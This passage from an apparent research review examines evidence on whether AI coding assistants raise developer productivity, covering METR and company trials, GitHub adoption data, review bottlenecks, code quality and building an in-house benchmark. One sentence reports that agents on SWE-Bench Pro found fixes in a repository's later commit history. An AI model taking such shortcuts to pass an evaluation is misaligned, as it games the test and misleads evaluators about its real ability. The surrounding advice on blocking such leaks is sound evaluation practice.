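METR presents the work as a pilot and published it as a research note, which gets less review than its full studies. With one task and two models, it can't show how much time a given lead on a benchmark saves. But its task is much longer than those in *The RealHumanEval*, which took people about six minutes each. A better model has more opportunity to make a difference over eight hours, so better models might help on larger work even though short exercises showed no clear gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o.

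### When a benchmark lead carries over

A higher score is a good guide to usefulness when the lead is large and the benchmark's tasks, requests and harness resemble the buyer's own. *RealSWE* (2026) changes only the requests, replacing the original benchmark's fuller descriptions with sparse instructions like those real users write. All seven models solved fewer tasks, and each lost a similar share of its original score. If two models start at 60% and 30% and both lose a fifth, they finish at 48% and 24%, which is still a large gap.

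The change to realistic requests mattered more among models with similar scores. Four models near the top of the original leaderboard were within 1.7 points of one another, and the range grew to 3.3 points with realistic requests. Someone who relied on the original ranking would have chosen a more expensive model that wasn't measurably better.

The harness, the system around a model, can easily outweigh gaps of that size. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that changing a single part of it can move a model's score about as much as moving to the next generation of models. They work for Tessl, a software company, but results from *Copilot Arena* support their claim. Many of its models were trained for chat, and when asked to fill in missing code, they often repeated code that was already there. Without any change to the models, a different prompt and some automatic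 tidying of the output raised pass@1 on these tasks from 56.1% to 73.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 7.4% to 49% for Llama 3.1 70B.

The best model may also differ between developers. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) replayed 58 recorded coding sessions with five models in the same harness, using simulated users based on the original ones. It scored each model by the share of the user's goals it met, multiplied by (r + 1)/(s + 1), where r is the number of follow-up messages the real user sent and s is the number the simulated user needed. A model that met 80% of the goals after five follow-ups, where the real user had sent three, would score 0.8 × 4/6, or about 0.53. Which model scored highest depended on whether users gave all the details at the start or made requests as the work went on.

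Kim and colleagues then showed 16 people simulated replays of their own past sessions with three different agents. Fourteen changed their ranking of the agents, and ten changed their first choice. These were only opinions, and in *The RealHumanEval* people's opinions didn't match their speed. But the participants knew the work well, and most concluded that their earlier ranking didn't suit it.

A benchmark can rank models correctly even if none of them is good enough to work alone. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two models that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. A team that switches to the leading model may well get better drafts, but someone will probably still need to check and finish them.

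## Trials of developers with and without AI

Comparing two models shows which one helps programmers more, but not whether either is better than working without AI. To find that out, researchers need to know how long the same work would have taken without the tool. A programmer who repeats a task already knows how to do it, so researchers compare similar people or similar tasks with and without AI.

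Comparisons are harder to interpret when people choose whether to use AI. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that social scientists who had chosen to adopt coding agents produced more research than those who hadn't. This could mean that agents help, or that productive researchers adopt new tools sooner. Anthropic also ran a randomised trial, in which it gave Claude Code to 400 researchers who didn't yet use agents. After six months, the researchers with access had begun 14% more empirical projects than the control group but hadn't submitted or posted more papers. The trial therefore hasn't yet confirmed the advantage that voluntary users seemed to have, though a difference may appear later because papers take a long time to finish.

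### Assigning tasks, people or teams

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average. If researchers assign tasks rather than developers, each developer does some tasks with AI and some without, so differences in skill between developers largely cancel out and a small number of people may be enough. But every participant has to do about half of their tasks without AI.

If researchers assign each developer to work either with or without AI throughout a trial, those with the tool can take on different tasks because of it, as they would in ordinary use. But output varies widely between developers. In a Microsoft trial described below, developers averaged 0.86 pull requests a week before the trial, with a standard deviation of 1.49. Detecting a moderate effect against that much variation can take thousands of people.

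Assigning whole teams instead of individual developers helps account for AI's effects on colleagues. Suppose one developer at the online shop gets an agent and opens twice as many pull requests. The colleague who reviews them has less time for her own work. If she is in the comparison group, her lost time makes AI look better than it is. Putting both in the same group avoids this, but it makes the estimate less precise, because teammates' output tends to rise and fall together. With teams of m people and a correlation of ρ between teammates, the variance of the estimate is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Microsoft assigned 1,130 developers in teams that averaged 6.2 people. If the correlation were 0.1, the factor would be 1.52, and the trial would be about as precise as one that assigned 740 developers individually.

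### METR's trial of early 2025

In a METR trial, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) assigned tasks to be done with or without AI (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). They paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects to which the developers already contributed. The developers had an average of five years' experience with their projects, which averaged about 1.1 million lines of code.

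Each developer listed real issues, usually requiring two hours of work or less, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each issue. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and they mostly chose Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They submitted their changes to the project's normal review and reported how long they had worked on each issue, including any revisions.

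The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics had predicted a 39% reduction, and experts in machine learning had predicted 38%.

The simple averages differed by even more, 34%. By chance, the tasks with AI were somewhat harder, judging by the developers' forecasts of how long each task would take without it. Becker and colleagues used these forecasts to correct for the difference in difficulty.

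The researchers then examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers overestimated the tools, so they may have kept using them when they were losing time. They also knew their projects very well, so AI had less to contribute, and the slowdown was larger on the kinds of task they knew best. The projects were large and complex, and much of the knowledge about them was unwritten. A model had no way to detect, for example, that an odd-looking line supported an older version. The models were also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's outputs, and 56% of them said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. In the screen recordings, they spent about 9% of their time with AI reviewing and cleaning up its output, and about 4% waiting for it.

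These explanations are tentative, because the trial was too small to compare subgroups reliably. Lack of practice is another possible cause, since only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. But those who had used it slowed down about as much as the others, and the developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours of use.

The trial had a small sample of sixteen people, who reported their own working times, although Becker and colleagues found similar slowdowns when they measured the outcome in other ways. A more serious criticism concerns the choice of tasks. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, as well as large, open-ended ones. The 19% slowdown could therefore be accurate for the tasks in the trial but exclude the tasks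 on which AI would have helped most.

Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other developers or later models. They thought AI might well speed up work on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

### The 2026 update and the missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as agents such as Claude Code and Codex were becoming common. It included 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first, and more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new participants took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

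Both intervals include zero, so neither result establishes a gain. Still, the change from 19% more time to 18% less is larger than chance would usually produce, even though six of the original 16 developers didn't return.

METR thinks the new estimates probably understate the benefit of AI, mainly because some kinds of developers and tasks were missing from the trial. More developers than before refused to do half of their work without AI, so the trial lacked many of the people who expected the most from it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably led more of them to refuse.

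Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 100 minutes without AI. With AI, six take 96 minutes and four take 40, which saves 26% of her time overall. If she submits only the six that AI barely speeds up, the trial will measure a saving of 4%.

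Some developers also failed to finish tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks. If developers tend to abandon the hardest tasks, the ones they finish make work without AI look quicker than it is.

The reported times are also less reliable when developers run agents in parallel with other work. A task might take 50 minutes by hand, but with an agent take 15 minutes of the developer's attention and 45 minutes of unattended running. Recording the full hour would make the task look 20% longer with AI, although the agent saved the developer 35 minutes. Participants told METR that they found it hard to report their time when they worked this way.

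METR concludes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data is very weak evidence of how much more. The enthusiasm for AI among developers missing from the data doesn't settle the question, since participants in the first trial had also expected to save time. The 19% slowdown applies to experienced developers working on familiar projects with early-2025 tools, and shouldn't be used to estimate the effect of current agents.

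To reduce these problems, METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay and trials in which everyone does the same task, as in METR's comparison of Claude Opus 4.6 and Fable 5. Assigning people, instead of tasks, to work with or without AI would give participants less reason to hold tasks back. But more people would probably refuse to take part, because some would have to do all their work without AI.

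### Trials inside companies

Companies can include far more developers in a trial. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines three trials of GitHub Copilot at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The trials ran between September 2022 and December 2023, when Copilot was an autocomplete tool. Each company gave randomly selected developers access before the others and counted everyone's pull requests.

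Many of the developers with access to Copilot didn't use it. At Microsoft, only 8.5% signed up in the first two weeks, and two more emails months later raised this to 42.5%. Cui and colleagues therefore adjusted the difference between the groups to estimate Copilot's effect on those who used it. If 40% of the invited group use a tool, nobody else does, and the invited group completes 10% more work, the gain per user is 10% divided by 0.4, or 25%. The calculation assumes that the invitation makes no difference to those who ignore it.

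Across three trials with 4,867 developers, those who used an AI assistant completed 26% more pull requests a week (standard error 10.3 points, 95% interval roughly 6% to 46%). *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* has since appeared in *Management Science* with the same estimate. The combined estimate gives more weight to the more precise trials, so Microsoft's accounts for about 64% of it. Only Microsoft's trial had a statistically significant increase in pull requests.

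One reason for caution is that Microsoft owns GitHub and employs two of the six researchers. Another is that a further trial at Accenture collapsed when layoffs removed 42% of the participants, and including its data lowers the combined estimate to 21%. Evidence on quality was mixed. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of the work after developers adopted Copilot, but at Accenture the share of successful builds fell by 17%. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) points out that other field experiments have found no significant change in merged pull requests.

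*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial at Google that measured time on a single task instead. In the summer of 2024, Google asked 96 of its engineers to add a service that records messages from an imaginary product. They had to edit ten files they hadn't seen before, and they were finished when all the tests passed. Half could use three AI features in their editor: autocomplete, a tool that adjusts pasted code to its surroundings, and one that turns written requests into code.

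Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, 16% less than the 114 minutes taken by those without it. After adjusting for seniority and daily coding hours, Paradis and colleagues estimated that AI cut the time by about 21%. The 95% interval runs from 40% less time to 3% more, so the adjusted result isn't statistically significant. The adjustment mattered because 44% of the AI group usually coded for at least five hours a day, compared with 28% of the other group, and people who coded that much were generally faster.

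### Why the results differ

| Trial | Tools | Work | Change with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Copilot autocomplete, 2022–23 | Ordinary company work | +26% pull requests | +6% to +46% |
| Paradis and colleagues | Three editor features, 2024 | One set task in unfamiliar code | −21% time | −40% to +3% |
| Becker and colleagues | Mostly Cursor, early 2025 | Own open-source projects | +19% time | +2% to +39% |
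| METR, returning developers | Newer tools, from August 2025 | Own open-source projects | −18% time | −38% to +9% |
| METR, new developers | Newer tools, from August 2025 | Own open-source projects | −4% time | −15% to +9% |

Differences between tools can't explain the whole pattern, because the table shows a gain with the oldest and simplest tool and a slowdown with a more advanced one. The best evidence that newer tools help more comes from METR's returning developers, since that comparison is largely between the same people doing the same kind of work.

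Familiarity with the code is a likely reason for the difference between the Google trial and METR's first one. AI can save an engineer time finding things out in a new project, but a maintainer with five years' experience of the project often knows them already. The task matters too, because a small, common program with no existing code around it is close to ideal for a language model. Paradis and colleagues based their task on an earlier trial in which people recruited from a freelancing website wrote a simple web server, and those with Copilot were 56% faster.

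The evidence on general experience is less consistent. In the Microsoft trial, junior developers and those new to the company gained more from Copilot. At Google, senior engineers seemed to gain more, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Knowledge of the particular project may matter more than seniority, since a senior engineer can be new to a piece of code.

The trials also measure different outcomes. If developers work the same hours and their pull requests stay the same size, 26% more pull requests means 21% less time on each (1 − 1/1.26), which happens to match Google's estimate. But Becker and colleagues point out that a developer can split the same work into more pull requests. They avoided this by having developers define each task before the coin flip. Even so, some developers in the second trial said that the quality of their finished work, such as the code itself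 or the number of tests, differed depending on whether they could use AI, so the trial didn't always compare equal work. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in the research on coding assistants, while a typical study used only five, so two studies can disagree without either being wrong.

### Trials of agents in 2026

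Few randomised trials have tested how much current agents help professional developers. Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimate that Microsoft engineers who took up command-line agents in early 2026 merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. However, the engineers chose for themselves whether to use the tools.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial comparing two kinds of AI help. Fifty-four computer science students built a web version of a game similar to noughts and crosses. One group had an agent that edited their code. The other had a chatbot that gave only short explanations and generic snippets of up to five lines, so these students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1, an old model by the end of 2026.

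Students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on questions about their own code. Everyone then had 20 minutes to extend the game with only the chatbot's help. The agent group's results were not much better than the other group's, although the agent group had started from more complete code. When Balepur and colleagues compared students whose first versions were equally good, the agent group did worse. That comparison is less reliable, because a student who reached a given score with the chatbot was probably more skilled than one who reached it with the agent.

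A trial that stopped after the first task would have shown only the benefit. The longer-term drawback may also depend on who does the later work. In an experiment by Borg (2025) with 151 participants, nearly all professionals, developers extended code that others had written with or without AI. Those given the AI-assisted code were, if anything, slightly faster.

In a much larger trial in August 2026, described in *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, Bennett and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 6,806 employees of an Indian IT services firm to no AI, to Copilot with Anthropic's small Claude Haiku model, or to Copilot with a choice of Haiku and two stronger models, Sonnet and Opus. They expected about 5,000 of them to attend. Participants had seven hours for 14 tasks in an application whose code had never been public, and hidden tests graded their work. Half of the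 requirements were formal specifications and half were transcripts of interviews with a non-technical colleague.

The trial could show whether AI helps and how much a stronger model adds, but its registration gives no results yet. The researchers removed any task that the strongest model solved at its first attempt, so the trial leaves out work on which AI might save the most time. Employees without coding skills all received AI, and the researchers will count their score without AI as zero. Including these employees in an average could make the benefit look larger than it is for developers.

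### What developers' own estimates are good for

Surveys are much cheaper than trials and don't require anyone to give up AI. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median answers to three questions about the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times the value without AI.

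The two can differ because AI changes what people choose to do. Suppose the shop's developer uses an agent to build a sales dashboard in one hour instead of ten. She has worked ten times as fast, but she would never have spent ten hours building it by hand. If the shop values the dashboard as much as two hours of her usual work, she has only doubled the value of that hour. Estimates based on records of people's work have a similar problem. METR (2026) analysed transcripts from seven of its technical staff and estimated that tasks with Claude Code would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without it. METR treats these figures as a loose upper limit on the real gain in productivity.

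The answers about value may be too high as well. METR's own employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. METR also looked into seven respondents who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of only two, and concluded that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the respondents may not be typical. Nobody knows how far to correct such answers. METR knows of only one study that compared developers' estimates with measured times for the same people and work. In that study, its own 2025 trial, the average estimate was wrong by about 40 percentage points.

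Self-reports therefore can't establish whether AI saves time or how much. They are more useful for questions that don't require people to imagine the same work without AI. In the 2025 trial, developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell long tasks from short ones even though they misjudged AI's effect on their speed. The students with the agent correctly reported that they understood their code less well, but they preferred the agent because it was quick and easy to use. METR also learned about the withheld tasks by asking participants, because the recorded times couldn't have revealed them.

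## From more code to more shipped software

Most of these trials end when a developer finishes a task or opens a pull request. Customers benefit only after someone has reviewed the change, merged it, tested it with the rest of the product and released it. Two large studies from 2026 follow developers' work through more of these steps, and both find that AI increases the amount of code much more than the amount of finished software.

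### How a gain shrinks

Suppose each change at the online shop takes the team two hours to write, one to review and one to test and release. With 40 hours a week, the team ships ten changes. An agent halves the writing time. If the team can spend the saved hours on any stage, it ships 13.3 changes a week, a third more. If the agent's code takes an hour and a half to review instead of one, the team ships 11.4, or 14% more. If only one colleague may approve changes and she has ten hours a week to review them, then however fast everyone else writes, the team still ships ten, or 6.7 with the longer reviews.

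The size of a measured gain also depends on what researchers count. Lines of code, commits and pull requests can all exaggerate it. The delivery bug needs one extra character, so an assistant that fixed it with 40 new lines would look more productive by lines of code but do worse work. Developers can make more commits by saving their work more often, and more pull requests by splitting it up. Releases are closer to what users receive, but counting them can miss a gain, because a team that publishes one every two weeks will publish 26 a year whatever they contain.

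### From lines to releases on GitHub

Demirer and colleagues measured how adopting AI tools changed the public GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because someone who seemed not to use AI in 2025 might have been using it privately. The table shows the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting was over.

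| Increase after adoption | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Projects worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228% | 36% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Locally run agents | 741% | 109% | 65% | 26% | 20% |
| All tools, including remote agents | about 1,630% | 180% | about 150% | 50% | 30% |

The last row adds up the separate effects of autocomplete, local agents and remote agents, so the 30% rise in releases corresponds to the combined 180% rise in commits. The 20% rise in releases corresponds to the 741% rise in lines of code from local agents. Remote agents add nothing to the release figure because they can't publish a release themselves.

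These percentages are averages of each developer's own change, so they don't show how much total output rose. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 3 and another from 50 to 60, the average increase is 110%, but their total rises only 24%. This matters here because the least active quarter of developers gained 217% from local agents and the most active quarter gained 62%.

The release figures also cover far fewer people, because Demirer and colleagues could calculate a percentage change only for developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption, about 2,800 of the 17,300 Claude Code adopters. Developers who release often are probably more active than most, and active developers also gained less in commits, which could account for some of the apparent shrinkage in gains. This can't easily explain all of the shrinkage, because gains also fell from stage to stage when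 the researchers estimated them separately for developers with different levels of activity. Results also differed by tool, with releases rising by 29% among Claude Code adopters but hardly at all among adopters of GitHub's local agent or Codex.

These developers chose to use AI, and people often try a new tool at the start of a busy period. To see how much this could distort the results, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid account, were briefly more active but showed no lasting gain. Developers who adopted Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run, made 23% more commits in the long run, compared with 109% for local agents. Busy periods therefore probably explain only a small part of the rise in commits. They are even less likely to explain the shrinkage, because they would have to inflate the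 early counts much more than the later ones.

### What an elasticity of 0.25 means

To explain the pattern, Demirer and colleagues treat each stage as a combination of two inputs, the previous stage's output and the human effort of turning it into something larger. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. At zero, more of one can't make up for the other at all. For example, if every change needs an hour of review, extra code is useless without extra reviewing hours. At a very high value, a team could make up for missing review by writing more code. The researchers estimate an elasticity of 0.25, which is close to zero.

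Suppose AI multiplies the input from the previous stage by A while human effort stays fixed. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is multiplied by

[w × A^(−3) + (1 − w)]^(−1/3)

where w is the weight of the AI-assisted input. The −3 comes from the elasticity: (0.25 − 1)/0.25. For illustration, give the two inputs equal weights, so that w is 0.5. If the AI-assisted input doubles, A^(−3) is 1/8, the bracket is 0.5625, and output rises by about 21%. If that input becomes unlimited, the first term disappears and output rises by about 26%. Almost the whole possible gain comes from the first doubling.

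The table shows how much this depends on the elasticity, again with equal weights chosen only for illustration.

| Elasticity | Gain from doubling the AI-assisted input | Gain from an unlimited amount |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.50 | 33% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 39% | 700% |

For a doubling, the elasticity makes a moderate difference. For very large increases, which coding agents can produce, it makes an enormous one.

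The weight that best fits the GitHub data is 0.75, not 0.5. With that weight, doubling the input to a stage raises its output by 43%, and an unlimited input raises it by 59%. But a gain in lines of code has to pass through five such stages (files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases). Applying the formula at each stage turns autocomplete's 228% more lines into 9% more releases, close to the 10% that Demirer and colleagues measured. Even unlimited lines of code would give only 9.5%. If the model is right, by 2022 faster writing had raised releases nearly as much as it could, and any further gain has to come from help with the later stages. Agents provide some of that help, since developers using local agents produced far more commits and pull requests than the model predicts from their extra lines alone.

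The estimate of 0.25 is rough. The researchers fitted two numbers to five data points for a single tool and assumed both were the same at every stage. They also held human effort fixed, whereas the team at the shop could move the hours it saves on writing into reviewing. The estimate describes how gains shrank for autocomplete, and it does not establish a permanent limit on what agents can add.

### Finished work at 718 firms

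GitHub releases leave out most software that companies write for themselves or run on their own servers. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, measured finished work inside 718 firms, using about 300 million records of coding, tasks and meetings from January 2021 to March 2026. They compared changes at firms that had adopted an AI tool with changes over the same period at firms that adopted later or not at all.

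The comparison is fair only if the firms would otherwise have developed alike. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because buying such a tool involves security checks, legal approval and a pilot, and the time these take varies for reasons that have little to do with a firm's growth. Their argument is reasonable, but random assignment would be stronger, since a well-run firm might be quicker both to approve tools and to finish projects.

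After firms adopted agents, their developers added 30% more lines of code and made 20% more commits and 23% more pull requests. With earlier assistants, the increases were 12%, 9% and 5%, and only the increase in commits was statistically significant. These figures are much lower than those from GitHub partly because they count everyone at a firm that adopted the tool, including developers who rarely or never used it.

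To measure output, Chen and Stratton counted resolved issues in Jira, a program for tracking work. A firm marks an issue as resolved once the code is in use, so the count doesn't depend on how the firm schedules its releases. They also counted completed "epics", which are whole features or projects. Neither count rose significantly. For agents, the estimates rule out an increase in output of more than 12%. A firm that used to resolve 100 issues a month might now resolve 100 or 110, but probably not 123, which would match the rise in pull requests. A gain of 10% could still be worth far more than the tool costs.

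The firms' records suggest that code review accounts for the missing gain. After the firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and had more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

The number of resolved issues would understate progress if each issue had become larger. Chen and Stratton checked this by training a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and the average prediction didn't change. But Jellyfish, the analytics company that supplied the data, objects that developers may spend the time they save on extra testing or on cleaning up old code. The predicted time for a task doesn't measure how thoroughly the team did it, so the results may miss some improvement in quality.

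Counts of finished software can also overstate its value. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before spring 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly the same, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be worse, or users may have no time for more apps. Neither explanation has much bearing on software that a company writes for its own staff, who don't choose it from a store.

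### When reviewers can't keep up

One mid-sized software firm shows what can happen if a team keeps producing more code than people can review. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the firm's developers.

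The firm roughly reached its target after ten months. The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. He and colleagues compared each developer before and after adoption with coworkers in the same months, and attribute about a 1.5-fold increase to AI. The rest of the rise reached all developers at once, and the data can't show whether AI caused it. The gain from adoption was 44% in projects started since 2022, but only 12% in older ones, which was not statistically significant. This fits METR's finding that AI gave experienced developers little help on large, mature projects in early 2025.

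Because the number of developers also grew, the firm's total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

With 3.1 times as many pull requests, the 21% share still means about 1.7 times as many commented reviews as before. The number of reviewers grew almost as much, so each person reviewed about as many changes in detail as before and approved many more without comment.

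There was little sign that developers were splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet a numerical target. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and new features made up at least as large a share of the work as before. Bug fixes grew fastest, though, and He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or came from the new AI-written code. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold, so spending on the tool per pull request rose about twelvefold.

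If AI can review code, the shortage of reviewers may be temporary. At this firm, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change didn't rise as automated review spread. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same project. These results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence that automated review is good enough. Neither measure detects code that works today but will be hard to change next year, and some defects take longer than two weeks to appear.

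Automation also didn't remove the delay. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than others of the same size by the same author in the same month, and the average time from first commit to merge rose across the firm. The exact figure is uncertain because the difference may partly reflect harder work in the changes labeled AI-written. The firm measured its success by counting merged pull requests, which would not have revealed any of these changes in review.

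### Whether the code becomes harder to change

Problems that reviewers miss may slow a project down months later. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. The adopters added several times as much code as usual in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months.

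Two problems lasted longer. Warnings from static analysis, which checks code for likely faults without running it, rose by 30%. Code complexity, which reflects how many branches and nested conditions a reader has to follow, rose by 42%. Much of this happened because the projects had more code. Once the researchers accounted for project size, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and raised complexity by about 9%. They also found that development slowed after a project's code became more complex. They doubt that this alone explains why the early gain disappeared so quickly, and suspect that some developers became frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it.

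In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) used a similar method to study projects that began accepting pull requests from agents, mostly in the spring and summer of 2025. Projects with no visible sign of earlier AI use made 36% more commits, while those whose developers already had AI in their editors gained almost nothing. Complexity rose by 35% in the first group and 43% in the second. The second figure is hard to trust because complexity in those projects had already begun to rise two months before they adopted agents. Something else, such as a push to add features, may have led to both the rise in complexity and the adoption of agents.

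The best-controlled evidence is more reassuring. In Borg's experiment, *Echoes of AI* (2025), developers who took over other people's code found AI-assisted code neither consistently easier nor consistently harder to extend than unassisted code. The researchers assigned the code at random, and all of it was for the same web application, so differences between projects can't explain the result. But each developer inherited only one new feature. A 9% rise in complexity, spread over a whole project and many months, could easily be too small to notice in a single handover.

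## Building a test set from an organisation's own work

A team can find out which assistant does best on its own code by giving several assistants tasks that its developers have already finished. It can't learn this from other people's projects. The team can choose tasks that match its usual work, and if its code is private, the answers are less likely to be in the models' training data. Ganglani (2026), in *Benchmark AI Coding Tools on Your Own Repo*, recommends 20 to 40 tasks and thinks a team can get a credible result in a week. That many tasks can reveal a large difference between assistants, but not a small one.

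### Turning finished work into tasks

The team first lists everything its developers were asked to do in, say, the past three months. It then draws tasks at random from each kind of work, in proportion to its share of the total. The list should include requests that ended without new code, perhaps because the feature already existed. A sample of merged pull requests would miss these.

The shares can be measured in tasks or working hours, and the choice affects the score. Suppose bug fixes are 70% of the online shop's tasks but take 30% of its developers' hours, and new features make up the rest. An assistant that completes 80% of the bug fixes and 40% of the features scores 68% by tasks but 52% by hours. The score by hours is the better guide to how much work the assistant could take over.

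Next, the team restores the repository to its state just before the human fix, with the library versions, settings and test data of that date. Ganglani considers this frozen environment essential, because otherwise a change in the computer's set-up can make a tool appear to fail. Even after an old commit is checked out, a copy of a repository usually still contains the later commits, and agents found fixes there on SWE-Bench Pro. The team should delete the later history but keep the earlier history, which a developer would have had. It should also block the agent's access to the company's code host, issue tracker and chat archive, and to any part of the web where the fix might appear.

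Each request should be as short and vague as a real one. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes a task in CursorBench, Cursor's internal benchmark, consisting of an error report and the word "fix". The task descriptions in FrontierCode are a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, but Cognition also gives the agent the project's written rules on testing and style, which a human contributor would have too. Someone who knows the solution can easily hint at it or leave out something that only they know, so a colleague who hasn't seen the fix should read each request and confirm that they could work from it.

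Jain explains that Cursor gets realistic requests by tracing committed code back to the message that led an agent to write it. Any company that keeps such records could do the same. However, the resulting test set would leave out tasks for which the agent produced nothing worth committing, as well as tasks nobody thought to give it.

Finally, the team writes hidden tests that accept any valid solution. For the delivery bug, the tests should place orders of 49.99, 50 and 60 euros through the shop's existing checkout and read the delivery charge. They shouldn't call a new function by the name the human developer chose. The tests that came with the original fix are a useful start but may be too strict.

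The team can check the tests by running them on several versions of the code. The original code and a few deliberately wrong patches should fail, while the human fix and a second correct fix, written differently, should pass. The earlier patch that changed the line to `if total > 49.99:` would pass all three delivery tests, so the team needs a fourth, for an order discounted to 49.995 euros.

### What to hold constant

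To compare models, the team should give each one the same harness, project files, instructions, permissions, spending limit and time limit, and record the exact model version. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), shows how much the harness matters. It tested three sizes of GPT-5.4 in Terminus 2, a simple harness that gives the model only a command line, and in OpenAI's Codex harness.

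| Model | Terminus 2 | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% |

The full model led nano by 13.1 points in Terminus 2 but by only 2.6 in Codex. A team that used Codex might reasonably choose the smaller model, while one that looked only at the Terminus 2 results would probably pay for the larger one. Even a shared harness can therefore suit some models better than others.

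A team choosing a product should instead test each product as shipped, with its own harness and default settings, on the plan the team would buy. The tasks, requests, hidden tests and company rules on what a tool may access stay the same. Limits on money and time make more sense here than a limit on tokens, because token prices differ between models. Many models have an effort setting that controls how long they reason. According to Epoch AI, CursorBench runs each model at several effort levels and reports cost, tokens and steps alongside the score. The team should run all the products in the same week, since a maker can update one at any time.

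### Scoring the results

Passing the hidden tests is only the first of several measures.

| Measure | How to take it |
|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Run them on the finished patch in a clean copy of the project |
| Blind review | Ask the code's owners whether they would merge the patch, without saying who or what wrote it |
| Security | Compare scanner warnings, added libraries and access rights before and after the patch |
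| All-checks completion | Count the tasks whose patch passes the tests, the review and the security check |
| Repair time | Time a developer while she brings a rejected patch up to standard |
| Latency | Record the median and P95 time from request to finished patch |
| Cost | Add the price of every run, including failed ones, to the cost of the time people spend prompting, checking and repairing |

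All-checks completion measures the share of tasks an assistant can do alone, while repair time lets the team give it some credit for the rest. Timing every repair would take a lot of time, so the team can time repairs on a random sample of each assistant's rejected patches. If the developer gives up on a patch and starts again, the time spent on the new version also counts as repair time.

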